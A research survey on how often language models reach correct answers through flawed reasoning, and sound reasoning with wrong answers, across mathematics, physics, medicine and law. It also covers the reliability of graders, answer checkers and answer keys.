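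Judging errors could account for most of Gemini's low flawed share, but not most of o3's. Dekoninck and colleagues had about 10% of the proofs in their corpus marked twice, and the two judges agreed on 90.4% of them. From this they estimate that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time. If judges are as likely to pass a flawed proof as to fail a sound one, the correction formula from the previous section applies, with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. An observed flawed share of 8% then falls to about 3%, while a share of 30% falls only to about 28%.

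Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, marked only the proofs. They gave eleven models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and two experts marked each solution out of 7. They tested some of the models within hours of the problems' release and added five others after the first round of marking. The best average total was 12.6 out of 42, by a version of DeepSeek-R1 released in May 2025, after the problems were public. Seven of the models averaged 2 points or fewer. Because only proofs were marked, these results do not give a flawed share, but they show how low *s* could be under full proof marking for models of a generation that did well in contests marked on answers alone.

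The graders also saw that models often asserted that a pattern found in small cases held for all cases, a habit that would produce a high *g*. Petrov and colleagues point out that this can work when a problem requires only a number, but not when it requires a proof.

The scores are out of date. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, describe recent frontier models as remarkably proficient at these same competitions. Marks can also vary between experts. The researchers planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 problems, and two experts independently marked the 48 results from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

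### Why a flawed trace can reach the right answer

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts flawed reasoning traces by how they reached correct answers. The traces came from a small model, Qwen3-4B, after training that rewarded only correct answers. A language model proposed a list of causes, then four PhD students checked the traces and revised the list. The final list has six causes. The examples are from the paper.

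| Cause | Example | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked conditions | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* isn't 0. The solution is *x* = 2, so no harm is done. | 34 | 26% |
| Numerical coincidence | Simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two 6s, and gets 1/4. | 22 | 17% |
| Generalising from a few cases | Sees that *n*² + *n* is even for *n* = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is. | 21 | 16% |
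| Unjustified jumps ("miracle steps") | After some confused steps, suddenly writes the correct *x* = 1003. | 21 | 16% |
| Unproved assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral. The largest area does occur in that case. | 18 | 14% |
| Errors that do not affect the answer | Finds *x* = −5 where it should be 5, but the question asks for the absolute value. | 15 | 11% |

One response can contain several of these flaws. In the paper's main example, the task is to find all pairs of functions *f* and *g* on the positive integers satisfying a complicated equation. The model tries two simple pairs, which fail. It then gives the correct pair, *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1, without deriving it, checks it only for *n* = 1, and declares it the only solution. It also miscalculates *f*(*f*(*n*)) as *n*² instead of *n*, which does not affect the answer.

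Numerical coincidence is the cause closest to pure luck, and it accounts for only a sixth of the cases. In one example, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the y-axis. The question gives the point's position after six rounds and asks where it started. The model treated each reversed sub-step as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds. Its answer was still correct because two rounds always return a point to its starting position. The same mistake would generally have given a wrong answer with a process that didn't repeat in this way.

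Unchecked conditions, generalisations from a few examples and unproved assumptions together make up 56% of the cases. In all three, the model relied on a claim that it hadn't established but that turned out to be true. A mathematician would call these gaps in the proof. Whether they should count as flawed reasoning depends on what the evaluator needs. A student learning to write proofs should be told about them, while an engineer who needs only the number may not care. However, the gaps also matter for reliability, because the same habit will sometimes produce a wrong answer on another problem.

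The unjustified jumps seem to have a different cause. Mang and colleagues had the model answer each problem with no working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the question set, whereas 64 numbers picked at random from the AIME's range would include it only about 6% of the time. The correct answer was among the 64 for 83% of problems where the model's trace contained an unjustified jump, compared with 63% of those where the trace had other kinds of flaw.

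So the model often had some access to the answer before it wrote any reasoning. Mang and colleagues think it memorised some answers in pretraining, though they call the evidence correlational. If they are right, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning on a public benchmark partly depends on how widely the benchmark's answers had circulated before the model was trained, and the same model could have a lower share on new problems.

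The annotators labeled 859 correct answers, pooled from this model and a version trained on rubric scores. They found flawed reasoning in 14% of those on MATH, 41% on the AIME, 45% on the AMC (an easier contest that feeds into the AIME) and 53% on OlympiadBench. Only 71 of the answers were to AIME questions, so the small difference between the AIME and AMC figures means little. The ProcessBench figure for OlympiadBench is lower, at 32%, but it comes from different models and annotators.

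Stronger models made the same kinds of error less often. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which the small model had reached every correct answer through flawed reasoning, then had people mark one solution per question from each of four leading models of 2025.

| Model | Correct answers | Flawed among these | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
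| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

These percentages probably overstate the usual rate, because the questions were chosen for inviting flawed solutions. The annotators sometimes found o4-mini's reasoning hard to assess because its solutions were so brief, which may have inflated its figure. Some of the errors were real but narrow. For example, on a geometry problem with four points on a line, every model's solution failed to account for the different orders in which the points could lie.

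### Results from 2026

In the most recent of these results on frontier models, a physics study, Yeadon and colleagues found 24 correct answers with a false step. Only two had a substantive failure in the argument, and counting only those two lowers the flawed share from 16% to 1.3%.

The implied *g* changes just as much. Of the 107 traces with a false step, 24 reached the correct answer, so *g* is 22%. If only failed arguments count as errors, and all 83 wrong answers came from failed arguments, *g* is 2 out of 85, or 2.4%, which is close to what one would expect from luck on hard questions with open-ended answers. Both calculations use the same models and solutions, so the whole difference comes from the definition of an error.

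Even the broader count is uncertain. Physicists labelled most of the traces, and two language models separately debated and labelled all of them. The two sets of labels agreed 79% of the time on whether a trace contained an error. The lead author settled the final label for 16 of the 24 flawed traces with correct answers.

*Reasoning Jury* (2026) describes a panel of models that marked reasoning traces by the open model nemotron-3-super on the 2026 AIME. The model answered 80% of the problems correctly. Traces with correct answers averaged 0.99 defects, 0.17 of them classed as fatal. Traces with wrong answers averaged 4.86 defects, 2.31 of them fatal. At most 17% of the correct answers can have come from traces with a fatal defect, since each such trace contains at least one. The average of 0.99 for all defects doesn't usefully limit the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning, because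 it could reflect many defects in a few traces or one minor defect in nearly every trace.

Other recent figures are also low. In the previous section, 6.6% of correct answers scored 3 or less against a skeleton of reference steps, and a 2026 study covered in a later section found very low inconsistency on 500 MATH problems. These results all use different graders and definitions, so they can't establish a trend by themselves.

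*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the gap between answer scores and reasoning scores shrinks for the best and largest models. But it also quotes a 2024 paper that found the gap grew with model size and suggested that larger models may be able to give the final answer without having to reason.

Both results are compatible with the guessing model. A more capable model reasons soundly more often, which raises *s* and lowers the flawed share. But it may also have memorized more answers and detect more patterns it can't prove, which raises *g* and increases the flawed share.

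## Correct answers with flawed reasoning in medicine and other high-stakes fields

In medicine, the reasoning behind a correct answer can matter as much as the answer, because a doctor may use it to treat a patient. One question in Spain's entrance exam for specialist training describes an ex-smoker with chronic lung disease whose fingertips have recently become clubbed (swollen and rounded). Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, report that Google's medical model MedGemma-27B gave the correct cause, lung cancer. But it ruled out pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, on the grounds that fibrosis "is not usually associated" with clubbing, when it is a classic cause. The right reason, given in a physician's published commentary, is that fibrosis doesn't cause clubbing so suddenly.

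There are three reasons to worry about such an answer, though the evidence for them varies in strength. If the next patient has had clubbed fingers for years, a model that relied on the false claim would miss the fibrosis. A doctor or student who reads the explanation may believe the claim. And on a multiple-choice exam, a model can eliminate options for bad reasons and still choose the correct one, so its accuracy may be higher than its knowledge justifies.

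### Physicians' reviews of GPT-4 and GPT-4V

Most medical studies of language models report only accuracy. In *Critique of impure reason*, Sim and Chen (2025) found few that examined how the models reason.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, on 207 picture quizzes from the New England Journal of Medicine. The prompt asked the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to choose one of five options. Nine physicians graded these three parts using the official answer and explanation. GPT-4V chose correctly 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the physicians working without reference material. But 35.5% of its correct choices had a flaw in at least one part. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of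 the correct choices, the recalled knowledge in 8.9%, and the reasoning in 12.4%.

These percentages correspond to about 60 flawed responses among 169 correct ones. Some had flaws in more than one part, so between 21 and 36 (12% to 21% of correct answers) had a flaw in the knowledge or the reasoning. This range is a better figure for assessing the argument rather than the reading of the image.

Many of the reasoning flaws were probably mild. Graders could rate each part correct, partially correct or incorrect. The guidelines described "incorrect" reasoning as leading to a wrong conclusion, so flawed reasoning behind a correct choice was presumably rated "partially correct", which covers skipped steps and minor logical errors.

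The graders may also have missed some flaws. Only one physician graded each response in the main analysis. Across the nine specialties, physicians who did better on the quiz themselves found more flaws (rank correlation 0.92). When a second physician graded 34 of the cases, agreement was moderate for image descriptions (kappa 0.47) and higher for reasoning (0.70).

Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, tested GPT-4V on image questions for the US Medical Licensing Examination. A doctor, a nurse and a medical student compared its explanations for 150 questions with explanations written by experts. These three evaluators didn't know who had written each explanation or whether the model's answer was right. For the 95 correct answers, they had no preference in 61 cases, preferred the expert's explanation in 19 and preferred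 GPT-4V's in 15. For the 55 wrong answers, they preferred the expert's explanation in 47 cases and GPT-4V's in none.

The raters counted errors only in the explanations of wrong answers, so the study doesn't report what share of correct answers had flawed explanations. But 15 of the 95 correct answers came without an interpretation of the image that could support the choice.

Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, removed the options from exam questions, so that GPT-4 had to name a diagnosis. Two physicians then read 100 of its rationales without seeing the question, the official answer or the grade. They found false logic in 18% of the rationales for correct answers and 65% of those for wrong answers. (The paper also gives an average of 0.11 inaccuracies per correct answer. That can't be a count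 of the same errors, because if 18% of rationales had at least one, the average would be at least 0.18.)

The reviewers couldn't see the grade, so it didn't influence them. But they also couldn't see the question, so they couldn't tell when a rationale misreported the patient's case, and 18% may be too low.

### Measurements from 2026

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested four open models small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware. Each model had to give a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting every answer option. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged these reasons against physicians' commentaries on 108 questions. In 13% to 38% of their correct answers, depending on the model, the models rejected at least one wrong option for a reason the judge labelled wrong. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, did worst. The models were just as confident in these answers as in those with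 sound reasons.

No physician checked the judge's labels, and at least some are mistaken. In one question, the models had to reject the statement that a patient was unlikely to have a high level of protein in the urine. The judge marked three models' reasoning "wrong" for arguing that a high level was likely, even though the physician gave the same reason. The label "wrong" also covers reasons that are merely too vague.

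Ai, He and Guo (2026), in *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, graded answers and reasoning separately on MedCalc-Bench, where a model must find a patient's values in a case description and put them into a clinical formula. Qwen3-8B got 43.8% of the calculations right, and a model judge rated the reasoning not fully correct in 6.2% of those. Without a reasoning trace before its response, the model got 31.6% right, and the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning rose to 18.1%. A human auditor agreed with the judge on 94.6% of 400 outputs from the paper's four tasks, but the auditor's background was in mathematical and scientific reasoning rather than medicine.

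The paper is mainly about compression methods, which save memory by discarding part of what a model has stored about the text so far. Ai and colleagues let the model write a full trace, kept only the equivalent of about 200 words of it, and had the model finish its response. Across ten such methods, accuracy on the medical calculations dropped to between 33.6% and 41.5%, while the flawed share rose to between 13% and 21%. The method that best preserved accuracy lowered it by only 2.3 percentage points but more than doubled the flawed share, to 13.4%, an increase that a hospital would miss if it checked only the compressed model's accuracy.

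*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey, cites a much higher figure from a study of rheumatoid arthritis. According to the survey, a model diagnosed 95% of cases correctly, but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its traces. If both figures cover the same responses, at least 63% of all responses had a correct diagnosis and a flawed trace, which is about two-thirds of the correct diagnoses.

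*MERLIN-DDx* (2026) reports a more favourable result. A blinded audit rated as clinically valid about 92% of the diagnostic rationales that Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of Qwen3-8B, wrote for 42 hospital admissions. That rate covers all the diagnostic rationales, whether or not the answer was correct, so it doesn't show how often correct answers had flawed reasoning. At a later stage, when the model had to justify a specific diagnostic code, only 67% of the rationales supported the code.

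These two results can both be true because a rationale can be valid overall and still contain a wrong step. *Reasoning4Sciences* reports that in most leading models, about 90% of steps agree with established medical knowledge. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 65% of ten-step traces would contain at least one error.

| Study | Task and model | Grader | Flawed share of correct answers |
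|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Image quiz, GPT-4V | Physicians | 35.5% |
| Savage and colleagues | Diagnosis without options, GPT-4 | Physicians | 18% |
| Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues | Spanish exam, four open models | Model judge | 13% to 38% |
| Ai and colleagues | Medical calculation, Qwen3-8B | Model judge | 6.2%, or 18.1% without a trace |
| Study cited in *Reasoning4Sciences* | Rheumatoid arthritis | Experts | At least about 66% |

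None of these figures describes the strongest models of late 2026. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* tested a more recent model, GPT-5.2, on Spanish health exams, but used other models to label its explanations. Two of those models agreed only moderately on whether the explanations of correct answers were faithful (kappa 0.42), and no clinician validated the labels.

### Lucky answers with and without options

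Correct answers seem more likely to have flawed reasoning when the questions are multiple-choice. Ai and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The model answered 57.7% correctly, but 42.3% of those correct answers had reasoning that was not fully correct. The share was lower for the medical calculations, and difficulty can't explain the difference, because the model got fewer of the calculations right.

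Under the guessing model from the previous section, 37% of flawed traces on GPQA-Diamond still reached the right option, compared with 4% on the medical calculations. These figures assume that sound reasoning always leads to the correct answer.

Removing the answer options doesn't always make lucky answers rare. In Savage and colleagues' study, GPT-4 gave the correct diagnosis for 78% of all the questions. If its diagnoses were equally accurate in the 100 responses whose rationales were reviewed, about 14 of those responses combined false logic with a correct answer, and about 14 combined it with a wrong one.

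| Task | Form of answer | Flawed reasoning that still reached the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Medical calculation | Number | 4% |
| Graduate-level science questions | One of four options | 37% |
| Diagnosis from a written case | Free text | About 50% |

This is probably because a patient's symptoms, history and test results often point to the same disease. A false statement about one of them may leave the diagnosis unchanged, whereas a wrong number in a formula usually changes the result. In the rheumatoid arthritis study, at least 93% of the flawed traces must have ended in a correct diagnosis, far too many to explain by guessing. Most of those errors evidently didn't affect the diagnosis, although they could still affect treatment or mislead a reader.

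The same redundancy helps to explain how a model can misread an image and still answer correctly. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues gave two models 171 exam questions with the right image, no image, or an image from another question. Gemma-3-27B, the general model on which MedGemma-27B is based, scored 67.8% with the right image, 69.6% with none and 67.3% with the wrong one. It answered 58% of the questions correctly under all three conditions, so the text was enough for those. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a scan, and only a grade for the image description would show that the model had misread it.

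### Whether a flaw affects the next patient

A false reasoning step will cause an error on another patient only if the model relies on that step and it is relevant to the new case. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested whether models relied on the evidence they cited. Six models answered 150 medical exam questions and listed the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then deleted one listed concept at a time from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of deletions changed the answer. The rate was 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong.

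GPT-4o-mini attributed a newborn's condition to DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited facial abnormalities and a heart defect among its reasons. Its answer stayed the same without the facial abnormalities but changed without the heart defect.

Bolla and colleagues conclude that models often cite reasons that did not drive their answers. They deleted a concept the model had cited and checked whether its answer changed, which tests faithfulness rather than validity. The result is hard to interpret because a good doctor's diagnosis should often survive the loss of one finding if the others still support it. When the researchers reworded the questions without intending to change their content, about 22% of answers changed, averaged over the six models. Deleting a cited concept changed answers only about as often.

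These results weaken the first reason for concern but don't refute it. A more direct test would follow each case with a second one in which the same false claim would lead to a wrong answer. After MedGemma's answer about clubbing, for instance, a researcher could describe a patient whose fingers had become clubbed slowly and whose other findings suggested fibrosis. If the model again ruled out fibrosis, that would be good evidence that the false claim affects its diagnoses.

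### How physicians use flawed advice

The second reason for concern has better support, since trials show that flawed AI advice affects physicians. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. Half the physicians had access to only accurate suggestions. For the other half, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions for three cases. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the AI, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

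In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, Bihorac (2026) reports that physicians with access to flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the average loss on those cases was about 23 percentage points.

One case described a woman with drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease of the connection between nerves and muscles. The AI suggested ALS instead, citing results from an electrical muscle test that was not in the case file. A grader could have caught the invented test by checking the reasoning against the file, even without knowing the correct diagnosis.

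The trial doesn't separate the effect of bad reasons from the effect of a wrong diagnosis, because the planted suggestion in a case like this one contained both. It also compared flawed advice with accurate advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap may come from the benefit of accurate advice.

Bihorac also describes a 2023 study, led by Sarah Jabbour, that did have an unaided baseline. The diagnostic accuracy of 457 US clinicians fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw systematically biased AI predictions. Highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used did little to reduce the loss. This result may not apply to written reasoning, but it does show that clinicians can see a model's reasons and still not notice that they are bad.

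Neither trial gave physicians a correct diagnosis with flawed reasons, the case that matters most here. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* observes that studies of AI-assisted physicians have mostly examined whether the model's diagnosis is correct and neglected the influence of its explanations. It is therefore still uncertain how much direct harm a correct answer with flawed reasoning causes. A doctor who accepts the diagnosis may treat that patient correctly and only later apply a false claim from the explanation to someone else, which an experiment with unrelated cases wouldn't detect.

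A reasoning score can also help identify wrong answers. Under the accuracy assumption used above, a GPT-4 answer in Savage and colleagues' study had a 22% chance of being wrong before anyone read the rationale. The chance was about 50% if the reviewers found false logic, and 11% if they didn't. This helps in deciding which answers to recheck, though about half of the flagged answers would be correct. However, those reviewers were looking for errors, and a busy physician who consults a chatbot may not be.

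### Clinical benchmarks and rubrics

Answer scores can also be less reliable in medicine because diagnoses in hospital records are an imperfect answer key. In *MERLIN-DDx*, a clinician reviewed 350 cases and agreed with the reference diagnosis derived from hospital codes in only 77.1% of them.

Several groups have developed ways to grade clinical reasoning. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult questions with reasoning steps written by medical experts. Ten medical professionals also graded twelve models' rationales by the share of necessary steps each rationale covered.

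OpenAI's o3 answered the most questions correctly, at 69.2%. MedGemma-27B had the highest reasoning score, 0.759 out of 1, but answered only 38.4% of questions correctly. Across all the models, the correlation between accuracy and the experts' reasoning scores averaged only 0.44.

Zhou and colleagues describe individual correct answers with flawed reasoning, but coverage scores can't show how common such answers are. A rationale can include every necessary step and still make a dangerous false claim, and a brief rationale can be sound even if it omits some steps.

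A model judge given the expert-written steps ranked the twelve models much as the experts did, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.88, compared with 0.06 for a judge without them. Zheng and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, where their judge agreed better with people when it had no reference steps. The results may differ because the medical experts were themselves counting necessary steps, so the list matched their marking scheme. A missing line of algebra may also be easier for a judge to work out than a missing medical fact.

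Two models can reach the same correct diagnosis while one leaves out much more of the reasoning. *MedGuideX* (2026) presents a model trained on clinical guidelines. Its rationales covered 62.8% of the steps that clinicians had written, compared with 50.8% for GPT-5. Two physicians also compared the rationales on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. They preferred the *MedGuideX* rationale for completeness 36 times and the GPT-5 rationale 3 times. The selection of cases favoured *MedGuideX*, so the result shows that such differences exist but not how large they usually are.

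Two other instruments don't have results yet. The rubric that Jiang and colleagues propose grades seven areas from 1 to 5: factual accuracy, the reasoning process, diagnosis, the handling of time, uncertainty, safety and communication. A separate flag marks safety-critical errors, so that a good average can't hide a dangerous error. The rubric also adapts validity to medicine by requiring each step to be clinically defensible given the evidence at that point, rather than logically certain as in a proof. Nobody has yet tested whether different clinicians would give the same grades.

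*Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol for a larger study. The researchers plan to test six leading models with and without extended reasoning. Clinicians and model judges will first grade 180 responses to five cases, and no model judge will grade a model from its own family. If the model judges' agreement with the clinicians reaches a weighted kappa of at least 0.60, the model judges will grade another 3,600 responses alone. Clinicians using an earlier version of the scale, designed for human trainees, reached only 0.56 with each other, so the model judges may have to meet a standard that human graders narrowly missed. The researchers expect results in winter 2027.

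### Legal judgments

Courts also have to give reasons for their decisions, and a model can easily predict a ruling correctly by chance. In *LegalReasoner*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used 58,130 Hong Kong cases to train and test a system that predicts whether the court will support or reject the plaintiff's claim, so a random guess would be right half the time.

Their system scores each reasoning step on whether it fits the facts and the law, whether it advances the argument, and how often continuing from it leads to the court's decision. The step receives the lowest of the three scores. When a step fails, the system identifies the type of error and tries to correct it, for example by looking up the relevant law. The system's decisions matched the court's in 80.3% of cases, compared with 72.4% for the same underlying model after ordinary fine-tuning.

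These results measure agreement with the court, not how often a correct prediction rested on flawed reasoning. Shi and colleagues also measured how much of the court's judgment each model reproduced. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, predicted 61.6% of decisions correctly but covered only 32.2% of the elements of the judgments. That gap suggests that many of its correct predictions came with an incomplete account of the ruling, but some elements, such as the amount of compensation, are part of the outcome rather than the reasoning. Lawyers would have to read the reasoning behind the correct predictions to measure what share of them rested on flawed reasoning. The medical rates can't be used as estimates for law or finance, because that share depends on how many answers are possible and how much the rest of the evidence can compensate for an error.

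## Sound reasoning with a wrong final answer

If an argument starts from true premises and every step follows, its conclusion is true. In mathematics and physics, then, a response with sound reasoning can lose the mark for its answer in only three ways, and a fourth makes the reasoning merely look sound:

- The model makes a slip between its last sound step and the answer it states.
- The answer is correct, but the automatic checker doesn't recognise it.
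- The answer key is wrong, or the question has more than one defensible answer.
- The trace contains an error that its grader missed.

Medicine adds another cause, because a model can reason well to the most likely diagnosis when the patient has a rarer disease.

### Slips at the end

A model can derive the right value and then round it wrongly or pick the wrong option letter. Shukla and colleagues call such a response a "reasoning false negative".

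*EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on engineering problems, and domain experts traced most of the wrong answers to calculation slips rather than misunderstandings. Many other slips did not make the final answer wrong. A program that recomputed the arithmetic in each response found an apparent slip in 0.6% to 23.2% of correct answers, depending on the model. Experts confirmed 171 of the 189 apparent slips they ruled on.

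Letting a model run code removes many slips. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models research-level physics problems with and without tools such as Python and a search engine for papers. Over 209 pairs of responses, the number of parts that the models got wrong through calculation errors fell from 123 without tools to 67 with them. The number with conceptual errors barely changed, from 70 to 75. The models also had different computing budgets in the two settings, so the tools may not explain the whole drop. Both studies count slips anywhere in the derivation, not only in the last line.

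A model can also fail to state any answer. GLM-5.3 lost 5 percentage points on the engineering test, 4.4 of them because responses hit the length limit and came back empty. A score of zero for an empty response doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound.

### Correct answers that a checker rejects

Most answer checkers are programs with hand-written rules for deciding when two answers are equal. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, show that such rules can fail to match equal answers, such as 0.5π and 90° in geometry, or "3 hours" and "180 minutes". They tested three popular checkers on four sets of mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, one of them rejected 53% of correct answers. The checkers also rejected correct answers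 more often when they came from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers.

Checkers reject many correct answers for reasons unrelated to mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four checker configurations, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For the default setting of one widely used checker, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Adding a full stop after an expression could be enough to cause a rejection. These percentages are not error rates for real responses, since models don't produce such variants equally often. One checker also accepted a wrong answer, 10,001 instead of 10,000, because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%.

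In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers to mathematics problems that a checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of the answers were correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of these by hand and found one mistake in the models' judgments. The checker most often rejected correct answers because the answer or the answer key contained ordinary language.

The 38.5% can't be compared directly with Huang and colleagues' 14% because the two figures have different denominators. Xu and colleagues generated four responses to each of about 250,000 problems, for a total of about a million. If nearly all of these stated an answer in the required format, the checker accepted about 774,000 and wrongly rejected 87,000, about 10% of the correct answers.

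The same 10% rejection rate has very different effects on strong and weak models. Let *a* be the share of answers that are really correct and *r* the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. If it accepts no wrong answers, then

share of rejected answers that are correct = *ar* / (*ar* + 1 − *a*)

| Answers really correct, out of 1,000 | Correct answers rejected | All answers rejected | Correct share of rejected answers |
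|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 550 | 9% |
| 800 | 80 | 280 | 29% |
| 950 | 95 | 145 | 66% |

If a model is right 95% of the time, two-thirds of its apparent errors would be correct answers that the checker marked wrong. Not all of these would be scored as sound reasoning with a wrong answer, because some correct answers rest on flawed reasoning.

Using a language model as the checker brings other errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors. In one, on 500 MATH problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model-based checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. This makes it hard to interpret a result in *General-Reasoner* (2025), where a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that a language model had deemed correct. Some of the rejected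 answers may have been wrong, but the rules also handled lists, free text and responses that gave an option's wording instead of its letter poorly.

Huang and colleagues combined the two methods by having a model check only the answers that the rules rejected. The combination recognised about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were correct.

### Wrong and ambiguous answer keys

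Even a perfect checker can mark a sound answer wrong if the reference answer is faulty or isn't the only defensible one. Yeadon and colleagues found 16 faulty reference answers among 99 physics questions. They also describe a question with two defensible answers. It uses Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of load cycles it survives, and the solver has to assume a maximum number of cycles. The reference answer is based on 10 million cycles, but 1 million is an equally standard choice. A model that uses 1 million loses the mark even if its reasoning has no error.

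Medical benchmarks have similar problems. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. All twelve missed 107 of them, and on 94 of those, at least eight models chose the same answer. One question asks whether the Barthel index, a measure of how well patients manage daily activities, is adequate on its own for judging outcomes after a stroke. The answer key lists yes, but all twelve models answered no.

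Models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove the key wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the hardest questions. It judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions (61%) that every model had missed, and for 60 of the 445 (13%) on which the four leading models disagreed. No clinician confirmed these verdicts. If they are right, at least 4% of all the keys are faulty. The true share could be higher, because the audit covered only these 552 questions and would not have found a wrong key that most of the models agreed with. For comparison, Nananukul and Kejriwal cite an estimate that 6.49% of questions in MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge test, contain errors.

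Dropping the 125 suspect questions did not change the ranking of the twelve models. Errors in the answer key matter more when someone reads the answers marked wrong to learn what a model doesn't know, since many of those answers may be right.

Some benchmark questions have no correct answer, and others have a wrong answer marked as correct. A physician who reviewed medical benchmark questions for *Medmarks* (2026) found one whose four options read only "A", "B", "C" and "D", and others that referred to a missing photograph or summary. Medical students screening questions for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) removed one about which cranial nerve is associated with chewing, because the marked answer contradicted established knowledge.

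*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) found several kinds of faulty key in MedCalc-Bench, the clinical calculation test from the previous section. Some keys used values misread from the patient's notes, some combined the values incorrectly, and some gave a number for a question that nobody could answer from the notes. The paper proposes changing the last kind to "N/A". Under the old key, a model would be marked wrong for correctly explaining why the calculation was impossible, but might be marked right if it invented a missing value.

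### How often wrong answers have sound reasoning

When people mark both the reasoning and the final answer strictly, they almost never find sound reasoning with a wrong answer. All 83 wrong answers in Yeadon and colleagues' physics study came with a false step, as did all 29 in Guo and colleagues' olympiad study. The physics result partly follows from the method. The researchers had corrected the answer keys for 14 of their 79 questions and dropped questions with several defensible answers. They also counted any false number as an error, including one in the last step.

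Other studies report much higher shares. *Med-V1* (2026) tested two small models on whether a biomedical article supports a given claim. Two annotators reread 200 responses that disagreed with the answer key and concluded that 68% of one model's apparent errors and 71% of the other's were not real failures. Either the model's reasoning and answer were acceptable, or the claim was badly written. The paper describes badly written claims as less common than the other types of error. If they were rarer than each of the other three types, more than half of the apparent errors had acceptable reasoning and an acceptable answer.

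That share is specific to this task, where "supports" is often a matter of judgement. For engineering answers, which are numbers, the experts confirmed 75 of 86 "incorrect" verdicts, leaving about 13% in doubt.

Missed errors can also inflate the share of wrong answers that appear to have sound reasoning. In Savage and colleagues' study of GPT-4, reviewers found no false logic in 35% of the rationales for wrong diagnoses. But they read the rationales without the questions, so they could not have noticed when the model misreported a patient's case. Model judges miss errors even when given the question. Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in responses with correct answers, and each of four judges caught at most about a third. If a grader catches 70% of flawed traces, 30% of wrong answers will appear to have sound reasoning even if none do.

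### Settling a disputed score

The scoring rules of *PHYRD* show how to separate these causes. When a response disagrees with the reference solution, the graders check both against the conditions stated in the question, and look for errors in the question and the reference before they mark the response wrong. They then apply the decision to every model, so a correction prompted by a single model's disagreement also affects models that had matched the faulty reference.

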